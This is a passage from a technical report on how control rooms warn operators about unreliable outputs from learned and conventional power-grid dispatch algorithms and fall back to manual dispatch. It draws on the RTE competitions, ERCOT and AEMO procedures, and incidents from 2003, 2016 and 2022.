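The difference probably comes from how the agents planned. Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how possible actions would affect the lines, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones. It warned only if no sequence relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina chose one action at a time, using rules and simulation. It often sent a warning when a new overload appeared, and spent 10% of the time with less than 1 left in its budget, compared with 1.5% for the winner. SupremaciaChina also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate a warning would be, with a threshold of 70%, which improved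 its warning score by a few points.

Some of the last warnings before a failure were well timed partly by luck. In the second December and January scenarios, both agents ran out of budget shortly before they failed, and Marot and colleagues think the agents would otherwise have sent another warning.

A monitor outside the agent might have caught the January failure. A control room could easily count the substations that differ from the normal layout and set a limit on that number, without relying on the agent's own confidence. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*. They sorted almost 40,000 simulated failures into five groups, the largest of which had unusually many changed substations. That group contained about 60% of the failures of two agents that reconfigured the grid, and 10% of the failures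 of an agent that did nothing. The changes did not necessarily cause the failures, because an active agent also changes substations in the weeks it survives.

### Why simple rules work worse for agents that act

Marot and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace the agents' own warning systems. The software warns the operator when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. They combined this rule with an agent that took no action and with an expert agent that simulated many possible remedies. Neither agent survived any of the 24 scenarios, so there were 24 failures to predict for each agent.

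| Warning rule | Agent that does nothing | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also simulate the loss of each line the opponent may attack | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The rule works better for the passive agent because an overload that nobody relieves usually ends in failure. An active agent relieves many overloads by itself, so the rule uses up the attention budget on problems the agent then solves. The failures that remain tend to have more complicated causes, which the rule cannot detect.

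Engineers set a control room's existing alarms for a grid in which an overload persists until an operator acts. Once a company adds a learned dispatcher, the same alarm may mean that the software is about to fix the problem or that it has already failed to fix it. The warning system therefore needs data on the dispatcher's planned actions. Marot and colleagues suggest that a learned warning model would do better than rules, but leave this to later work.

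### From the 2021 competition to 2026

Lehna and colleagues tested learned warning models on a larger simulated grid from the 2022 edition of the competition. The models used the state of the grid to predict whether an agent would survive or fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model distinguished survival from failure in 87% of cases, in the original test data and in a separate set of scenarios from RTE. Its predictions were much less certain for failures 25 minutes away, to which it assigned an average 38% probability of survival, perhaps because a grid that is about to fail can look safe until it loses a line.

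In 4,057 of the 39,635 failures, the opponent disconnected a line whose loss always led to a collapse within 15 minutes. Such failures cannot be predicted from the current state of the grid, but contingency analysis can show in advance that the grid would not survive the loss of that line.

RTE and the Île-de-France region used such conditional warnings in the 2023 competition. An agent had to send an alert if it might not cope with losing a particular line in the next hour. Artelys, a software company, reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its own agent came first on the final leaderboard and scored 61 for its alerts, compared with 49 and 47 for the next two. The grid was again synthetic. Artelys says that designing the interface with operators is probably the most important remaining challenge.

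The simulation software, Grid2Op, now includes a reward for training agents to send these alerts. By default, after the opponent disconnects a line, the agent gets:

| | Agent fails within an hour | Agent survives the hour |
|---|---|---|
| It had sent an alert | +2 | −1 |
| It had not sent an alert | −10 | +1 |

This reward penalises false alerts directly, which the 2021 scoring did not. If *p* is the probability that the agent fails after losing the line, an alert is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and silence is worth −10*p* + (1 − *p*). An alert is therefore better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%, so an agent trained with this reward should send one even when survival is up to six times as likely as failure. Whether that is sensible depends on how much a false alert harms a real operator, which nobody measured to set these numbers.

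Since then, researchers have started to build the warnings into tools for control rooms. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents an open-source platform for power grids with alarm functions that predict an agent's failure and estimate uncertainty. The European research project AI4REALNET, which Bessa coordinates, planned to combine the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Spencer Jones, 2026) reports that the platform was available to users worldwide by June 2026. The project also has protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*). Tests that use these protocols could provide the evidence about human operators that the 2021 competition lacks.

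AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced three further contests for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic, but gave no details of the tasks. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulations to grids that several agents control together. Warnings could become harder to interpret on such grids, because one agent may be confident in an action that causes trouble in another agent's area.

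### Why most warnings are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose the dispatch algorithm runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and its result is unreliable once in 1,000 runs. The detector catches 90% of the unreliable results and wrongly flags 1% of the reliable ones. On an average day:

- there are 288 × 0.001 = 0.288 unreliable results, and the detector catches 0.26 of them;
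- there are 287.7 reliable results, and the detector flags 2.88 of them.

The operator gets about 3.1 warnings a day, and one in twelve is real. Someone who works 12-hour shifts would see a real warning about once every eight shifts and one or two false warnings on most shifts. The detector would also miss an unreliable result about every 35 days.

This many warnings would have exceeded the attention budget in RTE's competition, which recovers by only 1.5 a day. Many would also fall below the threshold in Grid2Op's reward, under which a warning is worth sending only if it has at least a one-in-seven chance of being real. It would be better not to send a warning with a one-in-twelve chance, unless missing a failure is worse than the reward's scoring implies.

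The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Case | Warnings per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.1 | 1 in 12 |
| The detector catches every unreliable result | 3.2 | 1 in 11 |
| It flags 0.1% of reliable results instead of 1% | 0.5 | About 1 in 2 |
| One result in 100 is unreliable, for example in a storm | 5.4 | About 1 in 2 |

Reducing false alarms raises the chance that a warning is real far more than catching the last 10% of unreliable results does, so a company comparing detectors should look at their false alarm rates first. The storm case shows that the same warning deserves more attention in bad weather than on a quiet day. After eleven false warnings, an operator may expect a twelfth and react too slowly when the weather changes, so the display should show how often recent warnings in similar conditions were real.

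The same arithmetic applies to Lehna and colleagues' model, which was 87% accurate on data in which half of the situations were about to end in failure, a far higher share than on a real grid. If the model were right in 87% of both kinds of case and only one run in 1,000 were unreliable, it would send about 38 warnings a day, and one in 150 would be real. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the researchers chose safe situations with heavily loaded lines, which are harder to tell apart from failures than a quiet night is. But a company that looked only at the accuracy could easily misjudge such a model.

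Requiring the detector to flag two runs in a row before it warns the operator would reduce false warnings. If its errors in successive runs were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. But successive runs use nearly the same weather data, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If half of the false alarms recur, the rate falls only to 0.5%. The detector would then send about 1.7 warnings a day, and one in seven would be real, assuming it still catches 81% of the unreliable results. Waiting for the second run also delays the warning by five minutes. That leaves enough time for an operator who needs 27 minutes and would have had 35, but not for one who would have had 30.

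### What industrial alarm standards add

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. The main references are ISA-18.2 (an American standard), IEC 62682 (its international counterpart) and EEMUA 191 (a guide from a British association of equipment users). Engineers wrote them for conventional alarms, such as one for a high temperature in a tank, not for uncertainty in a learned model's output.

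A common benchmark from this literature is that one operator can comfortably handle about 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and at most about 300. Three warnings a day is 2% of the lower figure. Even the 38 warnings a day in the pessimistic example would meet the benchmark, although 149 out of 150 would be false. Meeting it therefore doesn't show that the warnings are useful.

The benchmark also assumes that most alarms need only a brief response. If an operator needs 10 minutes to study each doubtful dispatch plan, 150 of them would take 25 hours, while three would take half an hour. RTE's much lower limit of 1.5 a day is for warnings that call for a complex study. Neither the benchmark nor RTE's limit comes from an experiment with operators who supervise a dispatch algorithm, so a company would have to find its own limit.

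Other parts of the standards are easier to apply to dispatch algorithms. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. A message that the algorithm's confidence has dropped from 92% to 88% qualifies only if the operator should do something about it. Otherwise, it belongs in a log or on a screen that the operator can consult. Under the standards, companies should also record the consequence of ignoring each alarm, the right response and the time available to respond.

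The standards also deal with *chattering*, in which an alarm switches on and off repeatedly because a value hovers around its limit. An alarm that compares a forecast range with the available reserve every five minutes could easily chatter too. The usual remedy is to start and end the alarm at different levels. For example, with 1,500 MW of reserve, the software could warn when the possible error exceeds 1,500 MW and clear the warning only when it falls below 1,300 MW. Both leading agents in RTE's competition used a cruder version of this, a minimum interval between warnings of 15 minutes for the winner and 25 for the runner-up.

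More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as an *alarm flood*, which an operator can no longer work through one by one. A single fault can cause a flood of warnings about predictions. If the weather data stop arriving, for instance, the software may flag the wind, solar and demand forecasts and every dispatch plan that uses them. It should send one warning about the weather data and list the affected forecasts underneath. Otherwise the operator has to work out the common cause when there is least time to do so.

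### What a warning should contain

A warning should state what is doubtful, where, by when the operator has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. Suppose that at 14:05 the software expects a line to become overloaded at 14:25, and a relay would disconnect it at 14:40. The warning could read:

| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| What is doubtful | The wind forecast for the western zone, which has been 900 MW too high for the past hour |
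| Where | The line from A to B, with an expected flow of 410 MW and a limit of 400 MW |
| By when | Start the study by 14:15 and call the plants by 14:25 |
| If nobody answers | The shift supervisor gets the warning at 14:10, and the software sends the prepared plan to the plants at 14:25 |

The deadlines are counted back from 14:40, when the harm would occur, using the time budget for the overloaded line: 5 minutes for the plants to respond, 10 for the telephone calls and 10 for the study. The study therefore has to start by 14:15. A warning that gave only 14:40 would make the operator think there was more time than there is. The supervisor also needs to be warned before 14:15, because a second person takes a few minutes to notice the warning too.

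The first line gives the reason for the doubt because the operator's response depends on it. If the wind forecast is wrong, the operator can switch to another forecast and rerun the algorithm. If the forecast is fine but the algorithm has found no way to relieve the power line, a new forecast won't help, and the operator has to look for a remedy. A confidence value alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

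Operators also need to know how to read an uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) covers a similar problem, in which a model predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads. It recommends involving operators in developing such systems or, where that is impractical, either training them to interpret the uncertainty or adding software that flags doubtful predictions. It also recommends that operators trigger a safety barrier rather than wait when a prediction is very uncertain.

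That advice suits a gas leak, because stopping the process is safe and an independent emergency shutdown system stands behind the operator. The cautious choice is less obvious in dispatch, where reducing a plant's output may protect one line but leave the grid short of power. The company therefore has to decide in advance, for each type of warning, what the software does when nobody answers. Holding the last base points may be right when a forecast is doubtful but wrong when a line is already overloaded.

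The software can report some doubts without interrupting the operator. Koster and colleagues propose a screen with a timeline of the next 48 hours, which marks periods with overloaded equipment in red and periods close to overload in yellow. An operator could look at it during a quiet moment, and the software would sound an alarm only when a response is due within the hour. They also propose an alert that an adopted plan no longer works, which is easier to understand than most alerts because the operator already knows the plan.

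### When the alarm system itself fails

A warning system can stop without the operator noticing, because an operator who gets no warning may reasonably assume that nothing is wrong. This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that left 50 million people without power. FirstEnergy's alarm software was conventional, but the same failure would be just as possible in a system that monitors a learned dispatcher.

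The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, and a press report by IT World Canada.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm processor gets stuck in an endless loop |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it |
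| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines fails, without an alarm |
| 15:42 | The lights flicker at the control centre, and staff realise that something is wrong with the alarms |

The alarms were out for almost an hour and a half. Operators did not know that three lines had failed after touching trees, so they "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. If a watchdog program had checked the alarm processor every five minutes, operators could have known by 14:19 that the alarms were out, 46 minutes before the first of these lines failed. NERC's later rule on monitoring alarm processors addresses this problem.

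FirstEnergy had no regular diagnostics for the alarm processor, so nothing alerted the support staff when it got stuck. The staff noticed the later server failures but did not tell the operators, and they did not fully test the critical functions after restoring the servers. A backup server did little to help because the fault was in the alarm software and began before either server failed. A watchdog that checked only whether the servers were running would have missed the first 27 minutes of the failure.

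The telephone call at 14:32 was another chance to discover the fault. When someone outside the control room reports an event that should have caused an alarm, the most useful question is why there was none. A control room could require a test of the alarm system after every such report.

The fewer false warnings a system sends, the harder it is for the operator to notice when it fails silently. At 3.1 warnings a day, a day without any occurs about once in 23 days if the warnings are independent of each other, and an attentive operator might become suspicious. The better detector in the table above sends about one warning every two days, so more than half of all days are silent and the operator can learn less from a silent day.

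The software should test the whole path from the detector to the screen. At fixed intervals, it could feed the detector a known bad prediction, marked as a test, and check that the warning appears on the operator's display. A separate computer should run the test and sound its own alarm if the warning does not arrive. That alarm has to go to the operators as well as to technical support, because the operators have to start checking the algorithm's results themselves. They should continue until the support staff have repaired the system and a test warning has reached the screen again.

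## Building the fallback from automatic to manual dispatch

Operators need a prepared way to run the grid without the dispatch algorithm when it fails. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2034* (2026) sets out its procedure step by step, and the current version took effect on 1 September 2026. The procedure covers conventional software, but a control room with a learned dispatcher would have to decide the same things: when to stop the software, what the plants do meanwhile, who gives the orders, and when the software may resume.

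### When SCED stops solving

If any module in SCED's sequence of programs fails, the operator first reruns SCED manually. This takes little time because SCED typically solves within 20 seconds.

The Resource Limit Calculator tracks the time since the last new solution. After 425 seconds, it activates *emergency base points*, a mode in which ERCOT blocks SCED's results from reaching the plants. ERCOT's *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006) proposed a design in which plants keep the last base points they received and the operator can raise or lower the total by hand. The current software may differ in detail.

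The operator then has to:

1. contact the Service Desk, which handles software faults;
2. announce a Watch, one of ERCOT's levels of public notice, on a hotline to the companies that represent the plants;
3. have colleagues post the notice on ERCOT's website and call the transmission companies;
4. monitor the regulation reserve and, when it is no longer enough to hold the frequency, enter a correction in megawatts;
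5. switch off the emergency base points when SCED has a valid solution again, and cancel the notices.

The correction in step 4 shifts the plants' base points to make the regulation reserve available again. The correction amount resets to zero once the operator commits it, so it is safer than SCED's ordinary offset, which stays in force until someone remembers to remove it.

ERCOT's guidelines for system failures also limit how far the frequency may deviate from schedule. The normal band is 0.03 Hz either side. It widens to 0.05 Hz during the return to normal operation, and the outer limit is 0.09 Hz. At ERCOT's conversion of 895 MW per 0.1 Hz, the outer limit corresponds to an imbalance of about 806 MW, three times the imbalance operators normally try to stay within.

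### A worked example

Suppose demand is rising by 40 MW a minute, the plants have 400 MW of unused regulation reserve, and the last base points match demand at the moment SCED calculated them. By the time the emergency base points start, demand has risen by

*40 × 425 ÷ 60 = 283 MW*

That leaves 117 MW of reserve, which lasts another 2.9 minutes. If the operator spends a minute on each of the three notification steps before checking the reserve, it will already have run out. A colleague should therefore make the calls, or the operator should enter the correction first.

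The result depends heavily on how fast demand rises:

| Rise in demand | Reserve used after 425 seconds | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW a minute | 35 MW | 73 minutes |
| 40 MW a minute | 283 MW | 2.9 minutes |
| 60 MW a minute | All 400 MW | None; the reserve ran out 25 seconds earlier |

The example is somewhat pessimistic. If SCED's last solution already allowed for the next five minutes' rise in demand, the shortfall grows only during the final 125 seconds. It then uses 83 MW of the reserve, and the operator has almost eight minutes. A company that adopts a timer like ERCOT's should check whether its own optimiser allows for this rise, because the operator has more than twice as long if it does.

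A shorter timer would use less reserve but cause unnecessary fallbacks. SCED runs every 300 seconds, so the timer allows a new solution to be about two minutes late. The setting is also easy to misread. Engineers enter 125 seconds on the display, and the code adds 300, for a total of 425. An engineer who thought the display showed the total and entered 425 would get a delay of 725 seconds, in which demand would rise by 483 MW and use up the whole reserve.

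After the first correction, the operator has to keep up with demand. When demand is rising by 40 MW a minute, the operator must add another 200 MW every five minutes. In the 2006 design, the operator doesn't have to choose plants, because the software divides the correction among the running plants in proportion to the room each has left. If three plants can still add 300, 150 and 50 MW, a correction of 200 MW gives them 120, 60 and 20 MW.

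This rule is quick, but it ignores the network. In the earlier example with two plants, SCED held plant A at 400 MW because its outgoing line was full, while plant B produced 200 MW. Each can produce 500 MW, so A has 100 MW of room left and B has 300 MW. A correction of 80 MW would give A another 20 MW and overload its line. The current procedure lets the operator set an emergency base point for a single plant. The operator has to give the company representing that plant the plant's name, the output, the start time and the duration.

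### Bad data and failed frequency control

When SCED keeps solving with bad data and produces erroneous results, the operator has to activate the emergency base points manually, because a timer does not help while new solutions keep arriving. The procedure puts this step before the call to the Service Desk, so the plants stop receiving wrong instructions before anyone has found the cause.

Someone still has to recognise that the results are wrong. On 31 March 2025, ERCOT (2025) told the market that routine maintenance of its energy management system had caused SCED to consider incorrect overloads of limits on the flow across groups of lines on 28 and 29 March. SCED was running on both days, so the timer could not detect the problem. ERCOT began to investigate whether it had to correct prices.

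A failure of the Resource Limit Calculator makes SCED's results invalid. It also disables the automatic switch to emergency base points, because the timer is part of the same program. The operator has to check that frequency control still works and then handle the emergency base points manually.

Frequency control carries the set points to the plants, so if it stops, regulation stops and emergency base points no longer have any effect. The operator then telephones one of the companies that represent plants and orders it to go on *constant frequency control*. That company adjusts its own plants to hold the frequency of the whole grid.

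If demand is rising, the chosen company needs spare capacity on plants that are already running, and if it is falling, the company needs room to reduce output. Its plants must also be able to change output fast enough to keep up with demand. Suppose demand rises by 40 MW a minute. Company X has 600 MW of spare capacity but can add only 30 MW a minute, while company Y has 350 MW and can add 60 MW a minute. Y is the better choice, even though it will use up its spare capacity in about nine minutes, because X falls behind at once.

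The operator gives the order, the company repeats it back correctly, and the operator confirms. The operator waits until this exchange is complete before ticking the on-screen box that puts ERCOT's own frequency control into monitoring mode. An electronic confirmation follows when there is time. If the company starts to run out of room to adjust its output, the operator orders plants belonging to other companies to help, and finally asks the unit commitment desk to start or stop plants.

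| What has failed | What the operator can still use | Fallback | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCED finds no solution | Regulation, emergency base points | Emergency base points, automatically after 425 seconds | Watch |
| SCED uses bad data | Regulation, emergency base points | Emergency base points, started by the operator | Watch |
| Resource Limit Calculator | Regulation, emergency base points | Emergency base points, handled by the operator | Watch |
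| Frequency control | SCED's calculations, telephone | One company holds the frequency | Emergency Notice |
| Frequency control and SCED | Telephone | One company holds the frequency | Emergency Notice |

Frequency control also suspends itself when the frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, and it stays off until the operator resets it, even if the frequency recovers. Operators therefore lose it during a severe disturbance. ERCOT's bulletin gives no reason for this design, but a likely one is that automatic corrections during a partial collapse could push plants in the wrong direction.

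### Western Australia's rules for a failed algorithm

Western Australia has its own grid, which the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) dispatches every five minutes. Under AEMO's *WEM Procedure* (2024), a draft update of rules from October 2023, every instruction stays in force until a new one replaces it. The procedure has no timer and no separate emergency mode. If the dispatch algorithm fails, AEMO sends nothing, and the plants keep following their last instructions.

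AEMO then tells individual plants to depart from those instructions where necessary, electronically if it can and otherwise by telephone. Each company that trades in the market must have two independent telephone services for this purpose. As a guide, AEMO's staff may use the schedules that earlier runs of the algorithm produced for several intervals ahead, adjusting them for changes in demand, forecast errors and plants that have since gone out of service.

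According to the procedure, manual dispatch is much worse than automatic dispatch. AEMO's staff cannot do the algorithm's calculations by hand, so they may have to add safety margins to their directions. In the two-plant example, an operator who loads the line to 360 MW instead of 400 MW moves 40 MW to the more expensive plant, which adds $800 an hour to costs. AEMO also expects to lose the signals that give companies advance notice of instructions and those that start fast plants automatically. Companies have to assume that both are gone and be ready to start and stop their plants themselves.

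Old signals can also interfere with new orders. When the algorithm fails, the electronic link to a plant often keeps sending the last target. If that target is 200 MW and AEMO orders 250 MW by telephone, the plant's automatic controls may return its output to 200 MW. AEMO can therefore require companies to switch off automated dispatch, and they must leave it off until AEMO tells them to switch it back on.

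AEMO has to publish a notice as soon as practicable, including when it expects the algorithm to work again. If the failure lasts less than 15 minutes, AEMO may publish the notice afterwards. That is sensible, since staff have more urgent things to do during the failure, but a company whose target doesn't change in those minutes can't tell whether the algorithm has failed or is working and has kept the target the same.

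If a problem lasts longer, AEMO can suspend the market. Under the Government of Western Australia's *Wholesale Electricity Market Amendment (Market Suspension) Rules 2023* (2023), it may then stop using the dispatch algorithm and direct plants to operate at particular levels. It must give at least two hours' notice before lifting the suspension.

The same rules specify which prices apply when the algorithm does not run. AEMO takes them from the most recent schedule that covers the interval and does not seem to contain manifestly incorrect data. ERCOT's market participants debated a similar question in July 2016, and one argued for keeping the last accurate price for one 15-minute period after SCED fails. Deciding this in advance helps because an operator who has to worry about the financial consequences may wait too long to stop the software.

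### An hour of wrong instructions in Australia

On 10 August 2022, the dispatch algorithm for Australia's eastern and southern states, a conventional optimiser, sent wrong instructions for 13 five-minute intervals while it appeared to work. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) describes how an update meant only to prevent long solution times introduced the error.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | AEMO installs the update |
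| 11:35 | First affected interval |
| About 12:10 | Staff identify the update as the probable cause and begin to reverse it |
| 12:35 | Last affected interval |
| 12:40 | First normal interval |
| 13:11 | AEMO publishes its first notice explaining the incident |

The optimiser calculates each of its limits from several formulas. After the update, it evaluated only the first formula in each limit and replaced the others with default values that AEMO had provided in case data were missing. One limit sets the reserve needed in case part of a large industrial load at Boyne Island suddenly disconnects. It includes a term that is normally close to zero but has a default of 1,100 MW, and the calculation multiplies that term by four. The reserve requirement therefore jumped to more than 4,500 MW.

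The optimiser tried to buy that much reserve, but not enough existed. It scheduled almost five times the normal amount of four kinds of reserve, and their prices rose to the cap of A$15,500 per megawatt-hour in every region. Another default implied that no conventional generators were running in northern Queensland, so the optimiser reduced output from wind and solar farms there, as it does when too few conventional generators are available to keep the voltage steady. Across the market, the error cut wind and solar output by about 1,000 MW. AEMO estimated that the extra reserves and energy would have cost about A$200 million if it had not revised the prices.

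A complete stop would have been much easier to notice. ERCOT's timer detects one in about seven minutes, whereas AEMO's staff needed around 40 minutes to trace this error to the software. They could see that something was wrong, but several safeguards had failed to point them to the cause:

- *Tests.* An outside company had certified the update with a set of test cases, none of which included a limit with more than one formula. The other tests checked mainly whether the optimiser was fast enough.
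- *Internal communication.* AEMO had classed the change as "non-functional", meaning that it should not affect any results, so most staff did not know about it.
- *Automatic checks.* AEMO's check for incorrect inputs looks for a large change in both a region's energy price and the flow between regions. A change in reserves alone does not trigger it.
- *Reruns.* When the optimiser can't satisfy all its limits, it automatically solves again with relaxed limits. These reruns "resolved" seven of the 13 intervals, but they used the same faulty software, and AEMO later had to revise those prices too.

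AEMO found no threat to the security of the grid, mainly because the software set the reserve requirement too high. An error in the other direction might have been more dangerous. The optimiser would have bought too little reserve at low prices while satisfying all its limits, and nobody would have had a reason to look for an error until a power plant failed.

ERCOT's rule for bad data would have supported stopping the software before the operators knew the cause. But the grid was secure, and manual dispatch across five regions would have carried its own risks. It would have been quicker to reverse any change made within the past hour as soon as the results looked implausible. Reversing the update took about 25 minutes, so if staff had started at 11:45, after two or three bad intervals, the optimiser could have been back to normal by about 12:10.

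AEMO has since replaced the default values with reasonable worst-case ones. It also recommended notifying more staff internally about software changes and having technical and business staff on standby. It promised to inform the market of major software incidents even before it knows the cause.

### ERCOT's outage of 7 July 2016

ERCOT lost its energy management system at 11:41 on 7 July 2016. The year comes from ERCOT's *Minutes of the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) Meeting* (2017), which cover a meeting three weeks after the outage. According to Dyer, a policy analyst for a coalition of Texas cities that buy electricity together, a technician had mistakenly loaded test data into the live system. The system failed completely for 24 minutes and then ran in a degraded state for another 78.

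ERCOT told the companies that schedule power plants to ignore the bad data and hold their output steady. If demand had been rising by 40 MW a minute, as in the worked example, 24 minutes of constant output would have left a gap of 960 MW. Holding output steady can therefore work only for the first minutes of such an outage, after which someone has to adjust output to match demand. An ERCOT spokeswoman said several layers of backup prevent real problems on the grid even if the system fails, and there had been no risk of a blackout.

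Communication was the weaker part. Dyer reports that ERCOT said it notified the schedulers immediately, but also quotes an energy director at the generation company NRG who called the market "pure chaos". At the committee meeting, market participants thanked ERCOT for restoring critical systems in less than two hours, but were concerned about communication during the event. The committee asked for a list of the problems, with recommendations. A hotline announcement that the system has failed omits a lot, such as which of the numbers still arriving are good.

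Other ERCOT software also failed that month. The summary for July 2016 (ERCOT, 2016) lists one emergency notice issued because SCED and the Resource Limit Calculator were unavailable, probably for this outage. It also lists five lesser notices about failures of the state estimator, the voltage security assessment tool and the hourly unit commitment study.

The 2016 outage, the Australian error and the incorrect overloads of March 2025 all began when staff were changing or maintaining the software. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 726* (2015) already required a hotline call 5 to 30 minutes before a planned database load, but a technician who loads the wrong data by mistake gives no such warning. A company can still have the fallback ready for every planned change, with the previous version available and an operator assigned to watch the first results. Retraining a learned dispatcher would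 count as such a change.

### Hold, simplify or stop

A control room that blocks its dispatch algorithm must replace it with something else. The table compares the options when demand is rising by 40 MW a minute and 400 MW of regulation reserve is available.

| Fallback | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last base points | 10 minutes without a correction | An operator has to correct the total every few minutes |
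| Follow the schedule from earlier runs | 80 minutes, if the schedule allowed for a rise of 35 MW a minute | The schedule may contain the error that caused the failure |
| Switch to older or simpler software | As long as its data are good | The company has to maintain a second system |
| Dispatch manually | As long as the staff can keep up | More expensive power and larger safety margins |
| Let one company hold the frequency | Until that company runs out of room | Takes no account of cost or of most line limits |

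The operator can use these options in sequence. The plants hold their base points for a few minutes while the operator starts the older software, and manual dispatch begins only if that software also fails. For a learned dispatcher, the older software would normally be a conventional optimiser. It needs a current model of the network and current offers from the plants, so a company that lets these go out of date to save money loses this fallback.

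Holding the last base points works well after a visible stop, when they were probably sound. After a period of wrong output, it preserves the error. If AEMO had frozen its instructions at 12:10 on 10 August 2022, about 1,000 MW of wind and solar power would have stayed switched off. The software should therefore also store the last base points that passed every check, so the operator can return to them. These will be out of date. If the error began 40 minutes ago and demand has risen by 40 MW a minute since, the operator has to add 1,600 MW to the stored total. The stored points may still be a better starting point than instructions known to be wrong.

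### Smooth transfer of set points

A handover can disturb the grid even if both the algorithm and the operator are right. Control engineers use the term *bumpless transfer* for a change of control that causes no sudden jump in the output. In dispatch, a jump occurs when the new controller starts from different set points than the old one.

A plant's target can change suddenly when the plant stops providing regulation. Suppose a plant has a base point of 200 MW, and frequency control has pushed it up to 230 MW. If it stops providing regulation, its target drops by 30 MW. Ten such plants would remove 300 MW at once, which exceeds the 270 MW imbalance that ERCOT's operators normally try to stay within. In Western Australia, AEMO may move such a plant to its new level in steps, or limit how fast it moves.

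ERCOT's 2006 design deals with the same problem when an operator corrects the emergency base points. In its worked example, regulation has already added 283 MW. If the operator then adds 283 MW to the base points and regulation stays where it is, the plants produce too much. The design therefore resets regulation with every correction, as a new SCED solution would. If regulation drops to zero immediately but the base points take four minutes to rise, the grid is short of power in between, so the software should lower regulation at the same rate as it raises the base points.

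Returning to automatic dispatch needs similar care. An operator may have raised a plant's output from 200 to 260 MW by telephone during the outage. If the software resumes from its last stored value, it will needlessly order the plant down by 60 MW. It should start from the plant's measured output and adjust gradually. AEMO also follows each spoken direction with a matching electronic instruction as soon as practicable, which keeps the stored values close to the plants' actual output.

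A learned dispatcher may also have trouble resuming control after a period of manual dispatch. Many learned controllers use recent history as an input, including their own past actions. If the developers trained the controller only on grids it ran itself, the history after an hour of manual dispatch looks different from anything in training. A company can test for this in simulation by handing the controller a grid that people have been running.

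### One holder of authority and a visible mode

Two controllers correcting the frequency at once can work against each other. If ERCOT's frequency control and a company on constant frequency control both detect a shortage of 300 MW, each may add 300 MW, leaving the grid with 300 MW too much. To avoid this, ERCOT's operator ticks the box after ordering the company to take over. While the box is ticked, ERCOT's software only monitors, even if the software recovers. To end the takeover, the operator tells the company to stop before unticking the box. This leaves a few seconds in which neither controller corrects the frequency, but the governors can cover that gap more easily than the grid can handle two competing controllers.

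The decision also belongs to one person. Under ERCOT's December 2025 manual, the system operator on shift decides whether a company goes on constant frequency control. Several companies may notice a falling frequency at the same moment, and each could have good reasons to help, but none should make that decision for itself.

Everyone involved must be able to see who is in control, because operators easily mistake one mode for another. ERCOT's operators have to infer this from several indicators, including a flag for the emergency base points, the mode of frequency control (on, monitoring, paused or suspended) and the time frequency control last ran. That time is the most dependable indicator because it stops updating if the program freezes, whereas the screen can continue to show "on" indefinitely.

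A new system could show the whole state in one place:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the base points | Operator, Real-Time Desk |
| Who holds the frequency | Company Y, by telephone order at 14:22 |
| Is the algorithm's output blocked? | Yes, since 14:20 |
| Age of the last trusted solution | 19 minutes |
| Plants under individual orders | Three, the next order ending at 15:00 |
| What has to happen before the return | Repaired wind data; three plausible solutions in a row |

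The other desks and the companies that represent plants need the same information. In Western Australia, a company has to know whether the target on its screen is a new instruction or an old one that nobody has removed. A time stamp on every target would let the company check this without a telephone call.

### No automatic return

ERCOT's software starts the emergency base points automatically, but an operator decides when to end them. Even if SCED solves again, its output stays blocked until the operator releases it. Many industrial systems are deliberately designed this way, because switching to a safe fallback unnecessarily does less harm than returning to software that is still faulty. An automatic return would also switch the plants back and forth between two sets of instructions if the program failed intermittently.

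The drawback is a longer outage, because an operator who is busy on the telephone may leave a working algorithm blocked for another ten minutes or forget the block altogether. A reminder that SCED has solved several times in a row would reduce this risk and still leave the decision to the operator.

ERCOT returns to automatic dispatch once the algorithm produces a valid solution, even after bad data. That seems too weak a test, because the Australian optimiser produced solutions throughout the incident, and seven of its 13 intervals passed the automatic reruns. After wrong output, the operator should at least know that someone has removed the cause. The algorithm can also calculate base points without sending them while it is blocked, so operators can compare its proposals with their own dispatch. If they are running plants at a total of 50,000 MW and the repaired algorithm proposes 50,100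 MW with similar line flows, the return is probably safe. A proposal of 53,000 MW would mean that either the algorithm or the operators' picture of demand is wrong.

Western Australia gives two hours' notice after a market suspension, which is much slower but gives companies time to update their offers and prepare their plants. That makes sense after hours of manual operation, but after ten minutes of emergency base points, the wait would only prolong the expensive emergency operation.

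### Independence from what has failed

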